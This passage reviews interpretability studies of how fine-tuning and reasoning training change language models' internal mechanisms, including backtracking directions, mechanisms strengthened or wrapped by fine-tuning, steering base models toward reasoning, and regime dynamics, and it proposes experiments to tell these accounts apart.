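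Other base models complicate this account, because they already backtrack a little. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6 per cent of cases. When they gave it a reasoning model's text up to the point where that model had written "wait", the figure rose to 18.6 per cent. Unlike the direction in Llama, the one they report controls this behaviour in base models as well as reasoning models. The base model may have been continuing the text in the same style, as next-word prediction trains it to do. But *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models pointed out errors more explicitly as their initial training progressed. Where a base model already has a weak form of the behaviour, "strengthening" may describe the later training better than "repurposing".

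### Strengthened and wrapped mechanisms

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) document a clear case of strengthening in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one box. The older model Llama-7B got 66 per cent right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82 per cent, although that training had nothing to do with boxes.

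In the base model, 72 attention heads were enough to reach the full 66 per cent. The same 72 heads reached 72 and 73 per cent in the two arithmetic models, which was an improvement but not the whole gain. In those models, the researchers found mechanisms with 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and the additional heads did the same kinds of work. When the researchers took the outputs of a fine-tuned model's heads that fetch the object's name and copied them into the base model, the base model performed as well as the fine-tuned one, so the two models' representations were still compatible.

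Fine-tuning can also leave an old mechanism intact and add a small correction, which *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls a wrapper. In one experiment, a small network trained mostly to count the letter *a* was fine-tuned to count *b*, on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. A network can succeed on these strings by counting the *a*'s and adding 1. This correctly gives 5 for four *a*'s and five *b*'s, but it also gives 5 for four *a*'s and two *b*'s. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. An investigator who saw only the fine-tuning examples would have thought the network was counting *b*.

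They found something similar in small language models trained to stop writing stories with plot twists. After one version of this training, 12 per cent of a model's stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining on twists raised this to 56 per cent, while a model that had never learned to write them rose from 12 to 31 per cent. These networks were tiny or artificial, and fine-tuning with larger steps changed some of them more deeply, so the results show what can happen in a large model but not what usually happens.

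### Learning when to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that base models can already perform the steps of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that later training mainly teaches them when to use each one. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into types of step and found a direction that produced each type in the base model. Then they had the base model write while the reasoning model determined which direction to add and when.

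Their best result came from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the base model scored 63.4 per cent, the combination 84.4 and the reasoning model 86.4. The combination therefore closed

(84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 91 per cent

of the gap, with directions added at only 12 per cent of tokens.

The control experiments make timing look less important. The score was still 77.8 per cent when the types of step were chosen at random, and 76.8 per cent with a single general direction. Choosing the right step at the right time added about 7 of the 21 points gained. The reasoning model also picked the best of several candidate words wherever a direction was added, so it may have contributed some of its own skill to the combination.

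The method worked much less well for the two Llama models in which Ward and colleagues found the reused direction. On the same test, the combination raised the base model's score only from 27.8 to 29.6 per cent, while the reasoning model scored 79.8 per cent. On easier school problems, it closed 56 per cent of the gap between the two models. A base model can evidently contain a signal that later training uses without having most of the reasoning model's ability.

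### Evidence of wider reorganisation

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, argue that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal dynamics as a whole. They recorded activations at the end of each sentence, compressed them into a shorter list of numbers *z*, and modelled how these change from one sentence to the next:

next z = A × (current z) + b + noise

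The model can switch between several regimes, each with its own *A* and *b*. Regimes might correspond to stages such as planning and checking. The results for four pairs, averaged over four sets of problems, were:

| Base model → reasoning model | Regimes in use | Chance of staying in a regime | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B → distilled version | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
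| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → distilled version | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → distilled version | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column, the distance from random switching, rose in every pair, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent evidence. But it adds little to the other two columns. If a model has *K* regimes and stays in its current one with probability *p*, and no other regime is especially likely to come next, the distance is *p* − 1/*K*. For the Llama pair, this gives 0.70 − 1/4.60 = 0.48 and 0.82 − 1/4.65 = 0.60, the same as the measured values. For the other pairs, the formula is within 0.02 of the measured values. The distance therefore rose for different reasons in different pairs. Llama's regimes lasted longer, while the two smaller Qwen models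 used about twice as many regimes. The rise is almost no help in judging whether the regimes follow one another in a more orderly sequence.

The difference between base and reasoning models remained when the researchers used only problems that both had solved, so accuracy does not fully explain it. But each model's activations came from its own text. Reasoning models write text with more distinct stages, which could produce more distinct regimes even if their internal mechanisms had hardly changed. Giving both models the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would help to show whether the difference comes from the text or the mechanisms.

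In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues nudged base models towards the reasoning models' dynamics, and the base models did better on hard problems. This suggests that the dynamics affect performance. However, the base models had consistently failed these problems before, so the nudges could not have made their results worse.

Reorganisation and reuse are also compatible. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies and stabilises structure already in the base model, because rewards for a whole solution favour sticking to a strategy. This explanation could apply directly to QwQ-32B, but only indirectly to the three distilled models, which learned from another model's text.

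### How to tell the possibilities apart

The most direct test of reuse would be to remove the direction from the base model and keep it out throughout reasoning training. The direction mattered if the model then learned to backtrack more slowly or less well, and was convenient but replaceable if the model learned just as fast. Removing the direction only from the finished model would instead test whether backtracking now depends on it.

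Researchers could also copy layers from the reasoning model into the base model until adding the direction made the base model backtrack. If a few layers were enough, training had attached a small new mechanism to a signal the base model already had, whereas needing nearly all of them would mean the change was more widespread. It would be evidence that training had created a new direction if a direction controlled backtracking in the reasoning model but had no counterpart in the base model that worked when added to the reasoning model.

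With reuse, an explanation of the finished model needs next-word prediction to account for what the direction responds to and reasoning training to account for what it now causes. An investigator should then expect the direction to have properties that do nothing for backtracking, such as being present in passages where the model never goes back. With new construction, the objective of the reasoning training is a better guide, and it makes more sense to ask what design would best catch errors. With reorganisation, there may be no separate backtracking part, and the explanation would have to describe many parts working together over several sentences.

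For the Llama pair, the evidence suggests that the reasoning model responds in a new way to a signal already present in its base model. This response is still unexplained, and it could be a small addition or part of a much wider change.
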